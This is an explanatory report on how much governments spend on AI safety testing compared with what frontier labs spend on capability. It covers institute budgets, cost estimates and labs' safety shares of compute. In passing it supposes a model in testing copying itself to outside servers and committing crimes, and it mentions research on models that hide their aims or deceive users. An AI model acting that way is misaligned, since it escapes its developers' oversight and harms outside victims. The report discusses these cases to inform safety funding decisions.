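# How Much Governments Should Spend on AI Safety Relative to Private Spending on AI Capability

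## What is being sized and why companies underfund it

Governments spend millions of dollars a year finding out whether advanced AI systems are dangerous, while companies spend tens of billions making those systems more powerful. The American testing centre, CAISSI (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Both are AI institutes, meaning government bodies that test advanced AI and research its risks. The companies that develop the most capable models are known as frontier labs. One of them, OpenAI, spent more than $5 billion on research and development in 2024, by an estimate that Trout (2025) cites in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*

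People quote such pairs of figures to argue that public spending is too low. To judge that argument, one has to know what the figures count and why a company might leave worthwhile safety work undone.

### What the money pays for

A government budget line for AI safety can cover quite different jobs. Safety research makes AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, whoever pays for it. Evaluation tests what a system can do and how it fails. Enforcement makes companies act on the findings, through rules, inspectors and penalties. American car safety combines testing with rule-making. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. CAISSI began with companies that volunteered details of their models, and it has lately stopped publishing its reports. The safety accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White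 House in September 2026 commits them to audits but sets no penalties, as Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. A budget that pays for good testing could be far too small for a regulator with inspectors.

Capability spending here means what companies spend to make AI systems more powerful, chiefly on research computing and research staff, excluding the cost of serving customers. Gan divides a lab's computing power among serving customers, research that makes models stronger, and safety research. All three use the same chips, so giving more computing power to one leaves less for the others.

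It also differs from capital expenditure, the money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. A data centre costs a lot to build and then runs for many years, with some of its chips serving customers and others training new models. Setting an institute's yearly budget against capital expenditure therefore compares one year's running costs with several years' worth of equipment, much of which isn't used for research. Adding capital expenditure to the cost of research computing can count the same chips twice. Comparing public safety money with private capability money also leaves out the labs' own spending on safety, which matters a good deal.

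### Why a company buys too little safety

Richard Nelson explained in 1959 why basic science is underfunded, and *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) generalized the explanation, which has since been applied to AI. Research produces information. A discovery costs the same to make however many firms use it, and sharing it costs almost nothing, so society gains most when everyone can have it free. But a firm that gives its discoveries away cannot recover what it spent on them. If it keeps them secret or patents them, it recovers something, but other people go without them.

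Selling the information is also difficult, because a buyer cannot judge its value before seeing it and has no need to pay afterward. In Arrow's example, someone who discovers that a metal resists heat might charge firms that use the metal, but would struggle to charge a rival who reads the result and starts testing related metals. Benefits that go to people who did not pay for the research are called spillovers. A firm also cannot easily insure itself against failed research, since insurance gives the researcher less reason to succeed. Arrow expected private enterprise to underinvest in research generally, and most of all in basic research, whose output is used only in other research.

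Trout argues that AI safety fits the description. Much of the field is young, its products are ideas and algorithms, and the costs come up front. Suppose a lab found a way to detect when a model was hiding its aims. Competitors could copy the method if the lab published it. Keeping it secret would leave rivals' models as dangerous as before, and the lab would be exposed to that danger along with everyone else.

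Spillovers alone don't explain why companies would underfund safety more than capability, though. Capability research has spillovers too, and companies still spend heavily on it. A firm also needs good researchers of its own to use what others publish, which gives it some reason to do research even when the results leak.

One possible reason companies underfund safety is that much of the harm falls on outsiders. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a company has less reason to pay to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, such as when AI systems produce intimate images of people without their consent. The victims suffer the harm, and the product's price does not reflect it. Gan applies the same reasoning to catastrophes that would ruin the whole industry. In his model, each of three similar labs counts only about a third of the danger that its haste creates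 for all three, and none counts losses to the general public.

Competition also pushes companies to underfund safety. A lab that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a trap in which one company cuts its testing to ship sooner, the others feel pressure to follow, and all of them can end up spending less on safety than they would like without any of them gaining an advantage.

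In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a race of this sort. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. After five rounds, each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

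The researchers had predicted that a higher ceiling would make people more careful and that players' attitudes to risk would predict their choices, but the data supported neither prediction. Players facing a 90 percent ceiling were no more careful than those facing 60 percent. Instead, the 338 participants tended to play unsafely after their rival had just done so. Falling behind had a similar effect, though it was less consistent statistically. These findings are tentative because the researchers looked for the patterns after their main predictions had failed, and people in a short game are very different from a company's board. Still, only the player who took the risk bore the danger, so people raced unsafely even when they could not push the harm onto outsiders.

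The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market, and based its concern on economic theory and studies of other fields.

### What pushes the other way

Companies have reasons to spend on safety, and in some parts of the market those reasons are strong. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that sells to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such errors damage the agencies' reputations, and competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. Even in this market, where customers care about reliability, the provider may spend too little, because a safer model benefits every agency but the fees they negotiate do not fully pay the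 provider for that benefit. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors and leaves out catastrophes.

Liability should help with harm to outsiders, since a company that expects to pay for damage has reason to prevent it. But a victim may be unable to trace the damage to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread across the developer, the firm that built the application and whoever deployed it. Companies can also pay only so much. Based on 2025 finances, Trout thought it plausible that a sudden $20 billion liability would bankrupt many of the AI start-ups, though not the largest listed technology companies. Trout works for a company that insures AI products and proposes compulsory insurance as a remedy, yet he ranks insolvency below the race for market share as a cause of neglect.

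Reputation encourages firms to invest in safety when customers can tell careful firms from careless ones, but after a rare disaster customers may not try to distinguish them. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 brought a public and regulatory backlash against the whole American industry, and plant operators then set up a body to inspect one another. Until an accident like that happens, each firm can spend less on safety and still benefit from the good reputation of the others.

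Together, these forces act most strongly on failures that customers notice. For example, a firm that stopped its chatbots from inventing facts would win business, and Trout has little doubt that labs spend heavily on this problem. But if a model still in testing copied itself to outside servers and committed crimes from there, its victims would not be the lab's customers and would have no business to take elsewhere. Preventing the accident would be very valuable to them but might add little to any company's sales.

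The same work can fall on both sides of this line. Training models on human judgements of their answers began as a safety technique and turned out to make chatbots more helpful, and so companies had every reason to adopt it. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, found that improving such feedback accounted for 39 percent of the 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They then asked of each research area whether it would help a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. Three areas came out as likely to stay neglected without outside money:

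- building small examples of misbehaving models in order to study them;
- the risks that arise when AI systems interact with one another;
- designs that are safe from the start, for instance with formal proofs.

The list is now a poor guide to what is neglected, because the field has moved quickly in the past two years. The count also left out research that the labs chose not to publish. But the questions behind them are still the right ones for a public funder to ask.

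A wider count shows that companies do publish safety research. In the sample used in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which covers 2020 to March 2025, 255 of 1,272 corporate papers on generative AI (20 percent) were about safety and reliability, compared with 14 percent of academic papers. The corporate safety papers concentrated on testing and alignment (getting models to behave as intended) and gave much less attention to risks that appear after a product's release. Paper counts don't measure spending, since a cheap paper counts as much as an expensive one, but the pattern suggests a shortage in particular kinds of safety work more than in safety work overall.

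### Why the gap does not set the budget

Even if companies underfund the safety work that outsiders need, it does not follow that a government should spend more than it does. Nelson himself came to distrust that inference. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), he objected that market failure is at best an incomplete explanation for public research, because showing that one institution does a job badly does not show how well another would do it.

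In each of two hypothetical countries, companies spend $10 billion a year on AI capability and the government spends $100 million on safety, a ratio of 100 to 1. In the first country, the government's spending averts $500 million of harm, but a second $100 million would avert only $60 million more because the country's AI institute has already hired nearly everyone who knows how to test AI systems. In the second country, the government spent most of the money on a secure laboratory and has averted only $150 million of harm so far. Another $100 million would staff the laboratory and avert a further $300 million.

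On these numbers, only the second government should spend more, because another dollar would avert $3 of harm there but only 60 cents in the first country. Comparing ratios would miss this difference, since the ratio is the same in both countries. Comparing average returns would favour the first country, where each dollar has averted $5 of harm on average, against $1.50 in the second. The field in the first country has reached its absorptive capacity, which is the amount of new money it can use well given its people, equipment and ideas.

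Let B(G) be the value of the harm that a public safety budget of G averts. The average return is B(G)/G, and the marginal return is the slope, B′(G). A government should keep adding money as long as the next dollar does more good here than it would elsewhere. Arrow gave the same rule for public research in general but doubted that anyone could do the calculation. Instead, he suggested raising or lowering the budget based on past average returns. That is better than nothing, but the two countries show that the average return can be higher or lower than the marginal return.

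Capability spending affects the calculation through B. Stronger models may need new kinds of tests and may do more damage when they fail, and either change raises the value of another public dollar. If capability spending doubles only because chips have become more expensive, the ratio changes without strengthening the case for more public money.

The labs' own safety budgets also matter because they may respond to what the government does. If each public dollar leads companies to drop 40 cents' worth of similar work, an effect called crowding out, it adds only 60 cents' worth to the total. Public money can also draw private money in, for example when a government laboratory develops a test that companies then pay to run on their own models. Delaney and colleagues warn that funders who ignore what companies are likely to do anyway risk duplicating that work.

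Since nobody can observe B′(G) for AI safety, a proposed budget has to rest on a substitute. The simplest is to set public safety spending at some percentage of private capability spending. This rule is easy to state and makes the budget grow with the industry. But the percentage needs a justification, and the budget changes severalfold depending on whether capability spending includes capital expenditure.

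A cost-benefit model comes closer to Arrow's rule. It multiplies the chance of a disaster by the loss, then estimates how much a given amount of spending would reduce that expected loss. To value small reductions in the risk of death in dollars, American policymakers use the value of a statistical life, about $10 million. If $1 billion of safety work cut the chance of a disaster that would kill 100,000 people by 0.1 percentage points, it would save 100 lives on average and break even. If it cut the chance by a full percentage point, the benefits would be worth ten times the cost. Hardly anyone can say with confidence which estimate is closer.

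A government can avoid such guesses by using precedents from other fields, such as the public share of spending on medical or energy research, or the cost of the agencies that oversee aircraft and nuclear plants, some of which are partly funded by user fees charged to the companies they regulate. This method assumes that those budgets were about right and that the work is similar. Alternatively, a government can list the tests and research it wants done and add up the cost of the staff, computing time and secure premises they require. The total is a sum that an agency could spend, but judging whether each item is worth its price requires a separate estimate of the harm it would avert.

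## Government budgets for AI safety and testing

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the instructions that accompanied the spending law for fiscal 2026, which runs from October 2025 to September 2026. Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million of that through CAISI. People often mistake the $55 million for CAISI's own budget.

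NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts the wider programme at $56 million for 2026, with the equivalent of 82 full-time staff. Much of it supports general work on measuring the performance, reliability and security of AI systems. That work may help make AI safer, but it differs from testing whether a new model can help someone build a weapon.

CAISI has also had money from outside its appropriation. IFP, a Washington think tank, counts a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. Adding half the loan to the $10 million appropriation gives the $15 million a year that IFP reports. The appropriation was also $10 million in each of the two previous fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026).

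Even an appropriation can differ from what an agency spends in a given year. In fiscal 2025 Congress gave NIST's AI programme $51 million, but NIST committed only $38 million. The programme had 81 posts and the equivalent of 67 full-time staff. For 2026 NIST planned to commit $70 million against an appropriation of $56 million, presumably by drawing on uncommitted money from earlier. Its commitments would therefore nearly double, although Congress had raised the appropriation by only about a tenth.

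### Proposals to enlarge the American centre

The White House has asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $27 million in fiscal 2027. This is the only programme increase in a request that would cut NIST's overall budget by more than half, mostly by dropping projects that members of Congress had added. About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models, and $5 million for research and published evaluations.

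NIST would create 34 posts but, because of vacancies, expects them to provide 25 full-time staff in the first year. Their pay and benefits would cost about $5 million, less than a third of the increase. Most of the rest would go to research contracts, other services, equipment and utilities.

The request also sets targets for testing reports. With the increase, CAISSI would publish eight in 2027 and twelve a year from 2029, compared with four and five without it. The extra money would therefore buy seven more reports a year from 2029, at about $2.3 million each if it bought nothing else. This is the closest the budget documents come to a marginal return, but they include no estimate of how much harm a report prevents. CAISSI's reports are no longer public, so the target is a poor measure even of output.

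*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives a slightly different figure for the same request, with CAISSI growing to $28 million. Funding for NIST's whole AI programme would rise by $17 million, including about $1 million to adjust existing work for inflation. Crediting CAISSI with the full $17 million would produce the higher figure.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican in the U.S. House of Representatives, has sponsored a bill to give the centre a permanent basis in law. The June draft of the bill, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would authorise up to $20 million for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to appropriate the money, and it often appropriates less than it has authorised.

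Funding over the six years totals $120 million, but the draft would close the centre five years after the bill became law. If Congress passed it this winter, the centre would close partway through the sixth year.

For that money, the centre would test models under voluntary agreements with their developers, compare American systems with those of rival countries, look for security flaws and help write standards. It would have no power to regulate, and no government could regulate companies using information they had given the centre. The draft would let it hire up to 15 experts outside the normal pay rules, with salaries as high as the vice president's.

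The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million "insufficient" for the centre's duties and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He withdrew the amendment, saying it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required", as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the cap on specially paid experts, because the right number was also unclear. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher sum but wanted to settle the amount later.

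A month later Obernolte said the true need was probably "closer to $100 million a year", according to FedScoop. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, agreed that CAISSI could use more resources, noting that it is hard to hire people who could earn far more in industry. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the $100 million amendment. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, ABC News reported. The company may be sincere, but its request may also serve its own interests, since a public tester can hold its rivals to the same checks. These statements show broad support for more funding, but they give no reason to choose $100 million over $50 million or $200 million.

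IFP tried to work the number out from the centre's tasks. In May 2026 it listed what the administration's AI Action Plan and the commerce secretary had told the centre to do, then estimated the staff and other resources each job would take. A limited centre would cost $26 million a year. It could run basic tests for the gravest risks and give policymakers a clearer picture of them, but it would have to drop many secondary tasks. A centre equipped for everything would cost $84 million, made up as follows:

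- $24.6 million to develop tests and standards;
- $13.7 million to monitor the field and run the tests;
- $10.2 million to share findings, work on international standards and deal with industry;
- $3.5 million to bring technical experts into government;
- about $32 million for support staff, computing, outside contracts and overheads.

IFP budgets about $350,000 for each employee, including benefits and other costs, on a salary of about $195,000. It adds 10 percent for overheads, then 10 percent of the subtotal for contracts and grants and 8 percent for computing. At these rates, $84 million would pay for roughly 185 people and about $6 million of computing time. The computing budget looks small for an agency that would test every leading model repeatedly. IFP also assumes that a good test can go many years without a major update, which seems optimistic when models improve this quickly. If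 tests become outdated sooner, the centre will have to keep paying people to build new ones.

IFP treats $84 million as a minimum in its summary and as an upper limit in its appendix. The difference matters because IFP also thinks that research on hidden backdoors and on resistance to attack could employ many more people before returns diminished. Its costing is still the most useful among the American proposals because a reader can dispute each item.

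None of these proposals had become the centre's budget by early December 2026. According to Gates and Szakal, the House's version of the 2027 spending bill would cut funding for NIST's laboratories from $844 million to $725 million. Spending more on CAISSI within that total would mean deeper cuts to other laboratory work.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST and two other science agencies, alongside quantum science and weather research. The committee's accompanying bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), is a draft dated November 12 and open to amendment, so its funding amounts are proposals. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reports that a stopgap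 law is keeping agencies open until December 11 and that funding levels remain unsettled.

### The British figures

Published figures for the British institute's budget include £100 million, £360 million and eight times the American institute's budget. These figures are compatible because they cover different periods.

The British government announced an initial £100 million in April 2023 for a taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute that November and was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported total government backing of £360 million, about $480 million. The newspaper set that total beside the $10 million that CAISSI would receive in a single year, so the 48-to-1 ratio between the two figures does not compare annual spending.

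The yearly comparison is much closer. If CAISI's $10 million is about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget, that budget is about $80 million, or £60 million at the newspaper's exchange rate. The £360 million would last six years at that pace. The institute is three years old, so the total probably includes funding for future years.

The institute has roughly 100 employees. Apart from senior leaders, they can earn up to £145,000. Even if all 100 earned that much, salaries would total £14.5 million, about a quarter of the yearly budget. Even with pensions and other employment costs, a large share of the budget must go to things other than staff, such as computing, contractors and research grants. IFP's equipped American centre would cost about the same as the British institute but employ nearly twice as many people, so either it would do less through outside researchers or IFP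 has underestimated what its staff would need.

The £145,000 ceiling, about $195,000, nearly matches the salary in IFP's model and is well above the $144,000 to $169,000 that NIST budgeted for its new scientists. The New York Times reported that many of the British staff had turned down pay packages worth millions at AI companies. A larger budget may therefore not lead to a larger staff unless the government can also pay more.

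IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it gave its centre the same share of government spending as Britain does. That looks too high. Britain's £60 million comes out of public spending of about £1.4 trillion a year, and the same share of the roughly $7 trillion in annual American federal spending would be about $300 million. Even this comparison understates Britain's effort, because the British total includes schools and local services that American states and cities pay for separately.

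### Other countries

The New York Times lists Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore as having institutes similar to Britain's. Most of the published budgets are small, and several cover more than one year.

| Country | Body | Budget | Period | Staff and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | About £60 million a year ($80 million) | 2026; £360 million in total over several years | About 100 staff; tests for cyber, chemical and biological dangers and for manipulation of people |
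| United States | CAISSI | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan | Fiscal 2026 | Part of NIST's 82 AI staff; tests of capabilities, national security risks, Chinese models and the security of AI agents |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million in total, or C$10 million a year ($7 million) | Five years from 2024 | Research on the risks of advanced AI and how to reduce them |
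| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, at the Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million in total for the whole centre | From 2022 | Model testing, alongside research on privacy and other ways to make technology trustworthy |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million in total | Announced in 2025 | Testing new systems and advising government |

The list of American tests comes from a presentation by NIST (2026). Canada's average of about $7 million a year is close to CAISSI's appropriation, although Canada's economy is less than a tenth the size of the American economy. Singapore's S$50 million also pays for work that has little to do with advanced AI, because the government funded the Digital Trust Centre in 2022 and gave it the role of AI institute two years later.

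Similar problems arise in Asia's larger countries. Japan placed its institute inside an existing agency that promotes information technology, and South Korea put its institute inside a state electronics laboratory. India chose a network of universities and other partners under its national AI programme. In each country, the host organisations bear part of the cost, and their total budgets cover much unrelated work.

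China's nearest equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, appeared in 2025 as a network of existing universities and state-backed research bodies. Much of what the Chinese state spends on AI safety probably passes through the members' budgets. Nobody can give a figure for China comparable to Britain's without knowing how the members divide those budgets, and the lack of a figure is weak evidence about how much China spends.

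Unlike the British and American institutes, the European Union's AI Office enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that apply to general-purpose models, and it can demand information from companies and seek fines. It has more than 100 staff, but its job also includes promoting AI research and helping European businesses adopt the technology. Only one of its five original units was named for AI safety. Counting the entire office as safety spending would therefore overstate the safety effort, while counting only the safety unit would leave out officials who enforce the law.

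### Research grants outside the institutes

Governments also pay universities, charities and companies to do safety research. Britain has the largest clearly labelled programme of those discussed here. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder of high-risk science, committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, which funds research into mathematical guarantees about how an AI system will behave. Delaney and colleagues listed this sort of work among the areas companies were likely to neglect. Spread over four years, ARIA's money would add about £15 million a year to British public spending on AI safety, equal to a quarter of the institute's budget.

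The Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute leads, opened in July 2025 with £15 million for research on making advanced systems act as their developers intend. Adding the whole £15 million to the British public total would overstate it, because some of the support comes from other backers, including the Canadian institute, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, which offered computing time. Some of the money may also already be in the institute's budget.

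In 2023 the US National Science Foundation began a $20 million programme on the safety of machine-learning systems. Here too a private funder, the charity Open Philanthropy, supplied part of the money. The EU's AI Office has also bought research, and in 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of outside help in assessing the risks of general-purpose models. These sums are small compared with the cost of the British institute, but they can fund researchers who would not take a government job.

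### What to count as public safety money

The largest mistakes in counting public spending on AI safety come from treating all public AI research as safety research. In July 2026 the American government committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific research. The Energy Department leads its 278 projects (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). The commitment is 500 times CAISI's yearly appropriation, but only the part that also makes AI safer, if any, should be included.

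Other programmes are harder to classify. Congress gave $30 million in fiscal 2026 to the National AI Research Resource, which provides academics with computing power and data. Roll Call quotes Obernolte saying that researchers need such tools to develop "safe and trustworthy AI". One university team could use them to study why models deceive their users and another to build a better image generator, and the budget would not distinguish between the two. Counting only the projects that study safety would be sensible, but it requires project records and some agreement on what safety research is.

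Budgets can also understate what governments do. IFP expects the Energy and Homeland Security departments to help build tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, since they already employ specialists in these fields. Other agencies can lend CAISSI staff without charge. The British institute has priority access to public supercomputers funded by a separate programme. None of this public spending on AI safety appears in an AI institute's budget. If another agency pays CAISSI to run a test, budgets can instead overstate spending, because the same money may appear in both agencies' accounts.

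The best figure to start with when comparing government spending with a company's annual spending is one year's appropriation for testing and safety research. Grants can be added in the year agencies pay them, minus any private contributions. Loans and borrowed staff belong on a separate line because they may not recur. By this method, the identifiable American total for fiscal 2026 starts at $10 million for CAISI, or $15 million with the loan. Counting more of NIST's measurement research as safety work raises the total toward $56 million, before adding grants from other agencies.

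## Company accounts: capability spending and the safety share

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported its computing costs in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. It spent $1.39 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025 and $5.56 billion in the same quarter of 2026. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) used the filing to work out how much of the computing served paying customers and so falls outside capability spending.

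The bill kept rising, to $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the investment research firm Sacra. The total for the first nine months was $18.8 billion, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025. The newer figures come from an amendment of November 2 whose quarterly accounts are unaudited, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

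Higher prices explain some of the latest jump. Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing on short-term contracts in the third quarter, and it told investors that such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The company did not say how much more. If the premium were 50 percent, all the quarter's computing would have cost about $8.2 billion under long contracts, still nearly 50 percent more than in the second quarter.

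### How much of the bill is research

By Gan's reading of the accounts, serving paying customers made up at most 38 percent of Anthropic's computing costs in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. Computing cost about $8.9 billion in that half-year, which leaves at least $6.5 billion for other uses.

The $6.5 billion covers free users and Anthropic's internal use of its models as well as research, so research spending could be a good deal smaller. Anthropic doesn't separate these uses in its accounts. It describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool" and plans the total instead of tracking each job.

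Still, Anthropic's service to paying customers grew more slowly than its other work, at a time when demand for computing exceeded what the company had. Gan infers that Anthropic sells less than its customers would buy so that it can keep chips for research.

Capability spending also includes research staff. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) covers only computing, but Epoch has also broken down total spending at three companies, two of them Chinese labs that went public in January 2026.

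| Company and period | Total expenses | Research computing | Serving customers | Staff | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $9.7 billion | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $2.9 billion, including other costs | Included under staff |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $314 million | $142 million | $38 million | $48 million | $86 million |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $312 million | $183 million | $9 million | $72 million | $48 million |

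Research computing made up 42 to 59 percent of expenses at all three companies, although Anthropic was some thirty times the size of the others. For Anthropic, Epoch AI had to rely on press reports of the company's projections, and it calls the result somewhat speculative. But the estimate has held up well. It implied that about 40 percent of Anthropic's 2025 computing spending went to serving customers, and accounts published months later showed that the share was at most 38 percent.

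The estimates in the table also depend heavily on how staff costs are counted. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on capability in 2025 if one counts only research computing. Adding all staff and other costs raises the figure to $7 billion, which is too high because many employees sell the product or keep it running. Both figures include whatever the company spent on safety research.

OpenAI has not published comparable accounts, but its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times the 2025 figure. Gan collects estimates that research and development made up about three quarters of OpenAI's computing costs in 2024 and about half in 2025. If the share is still half, OpenAI will spend about $25 billion on research computing in 2026. OpenAI's research share fell while Anthropic's seems to have risen, so one lab's share is not a reliable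 estimate for the whole industry.

### What the cloud companies spend

Google and Meta develop their models in-house and don't separate their labs' costs from those of their much larger businesses, so people usually quote their capital expenditure instead. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected worldwide capital expenditure on AI to approach $1 trillion in 2026, and found that spending by the largest cloud companies was growing by about 70 percent a year. This spending now takes up most of those companies' operating profits.

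Much of this equipment is not used for frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that the five labs with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. About half of Google's computing power went to its cloud business. According to outside estimates for mid-2025, Meta used roughly half of its own for the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI stresses that its estimates for individual labs are tentative, and those for Google and Meta are the weakest.

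Capital expenditure also can't be added to the labs' own spending, because some chips would be counted twice. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent one whole data centre and part of another from xAI for up to $15 billion a year. The chips appeared in xAI's capital expenditure when xAI bought them, and the rent now appears in Anthropic's running costs.

### Safety's share of research computing

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, provides the best available figure for a lab's own safety effort. Safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's computing for AI research and development during the week of July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research done by AI systems used about 12 percent.

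Anthropic published the figure as part of a proposal for slowing AI development in step with other labs. It chose to measure computing because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs to research, as Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. But Anthropic had no accounts built for the purpose, so it sorted that week's work into categories as well as it could. The estimate also covers only one week, so a large training run in that week would have lowered the safety share, and a large batch of safety tests would have raised it.

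The result also depends on what counts as safety work. A method can make a model both safer and more useful, as with the training on human feedback described earlier, so two honest people could sort the same week's jobs and get quite different percentages. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest counting doubtful cases as capability work, because a company under a cap on capability research would otherwise relabel its projects to escape the cap. A lab that wants to look careful has an incentive to count doubtful cases as safety work.

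Better records would narrow the disagreement. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that every lab log each job with its chip-hours, its user and the model involved, so that auditors can check the classification. They think extra safeguards could hold the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points of a lab's total computing, the logs would be accurate enough to police capability research, which takes 66 percent of the total in their example, but far too coarse to confirm a safety share as small as Anthropic's.

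If Anthropic spends as much on computing in the fourth quarter of 2026 as in the third, its total for the year will be about $28.7 billion. If 73 percent of that is for research, and 6 percent of the research share goes to safety, safety computing will cost nearly $1.3 billion. If only half is for research, the safety portion will still be about $860 million. Either amount is probably at least ten times the annual budget of the British institute. These estimates extrapolate from one week in July to the whole year, so they are accurate only to within a factor of about two.

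Safety's share of computing may also understate its share of the research budget, because much safety research needs skilled people more than chips. If a lab spends $4 billion on research computing and $2 billion on research staff, and safety gets 6 percent of the computing budget and 15 percent of the staff budget, it gets 9 percent of the total.

Some costs of safety appear in neither total. Anthropic told investors that it has delayed releases and limited early access to new models until safety measures were ready, which costs it sales. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played down its willingness to bear such costs to sound like a normal business. A company seeking investors has reason to do that, so the filing may understate what Anthropic would give up for safety.

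The 6 percent figure may not hold for other labs. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose, responsible AI development, alongside shareholders' interests. The share at other labs could be lower, though a lab with a different mix of research could have a higher one.

### Counting publications

Publications allow a rough comparison between labs. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. A Google language model estimated from each title the probability that the work concerned safety, capability or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to a yes or no, then fitted a curve for each company to show how its safety share had changed over time.

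Safety's share rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. It fell at Anthropic, which surprised Finke, who concluded that the company's reputation for safety dated mostly from around 2023. A reader soon pointed out that the count had missed a separate alignment site where Anthropic publishes much of its safety research, so the decline may reflect where Anthropic posts its work.

Counting publications also makes safety look like a larger part of labs' work than it is, and this problem is harder to fix. Labs share safety research fairly freely but rarely publish research that would help a rival build a stronger model. Google DeepMind's many papers on biology and other sciences further distort its figure, because they raise the total without showing how the company divides its effort on language models. Finke admits that the count also gives every item equal weight.

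The same problem helps explain why safety and reliability made up 20 percent of the corporate papers on generative AI in the sample described earlier, while safety took only 6 percent of Anthropic's research computing. The samples and definitions also differ, but the share of papers would exceed the share of computing if companies published more of their safety research than of their other research, or if safety experiments needed less computing. The computing share is better evidence for judging budgets, although it covers only one company for one week.

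### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over four years it would devote 20 percent of the computing it had already secured to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The pledge applied to a fixed stock of computing, and OpenAI's stock has since grown enormously, so the 20 percent is not directly comparable to Anthropic's 6 percent.

OpenAI could keep its promise in full and still devote only a small part of its current computing to the problem. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Twenty percent of the 2023 total is 20,000 chips, or 1.2 percent of the 2025 total. "Secured" might also cover capacity that OpenAI had ordered but was not yet using. Even if the pledge applied to everything running at the end of 2024, about 400,000 chips,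 it would come to less than 5 percent of the 2025 total.

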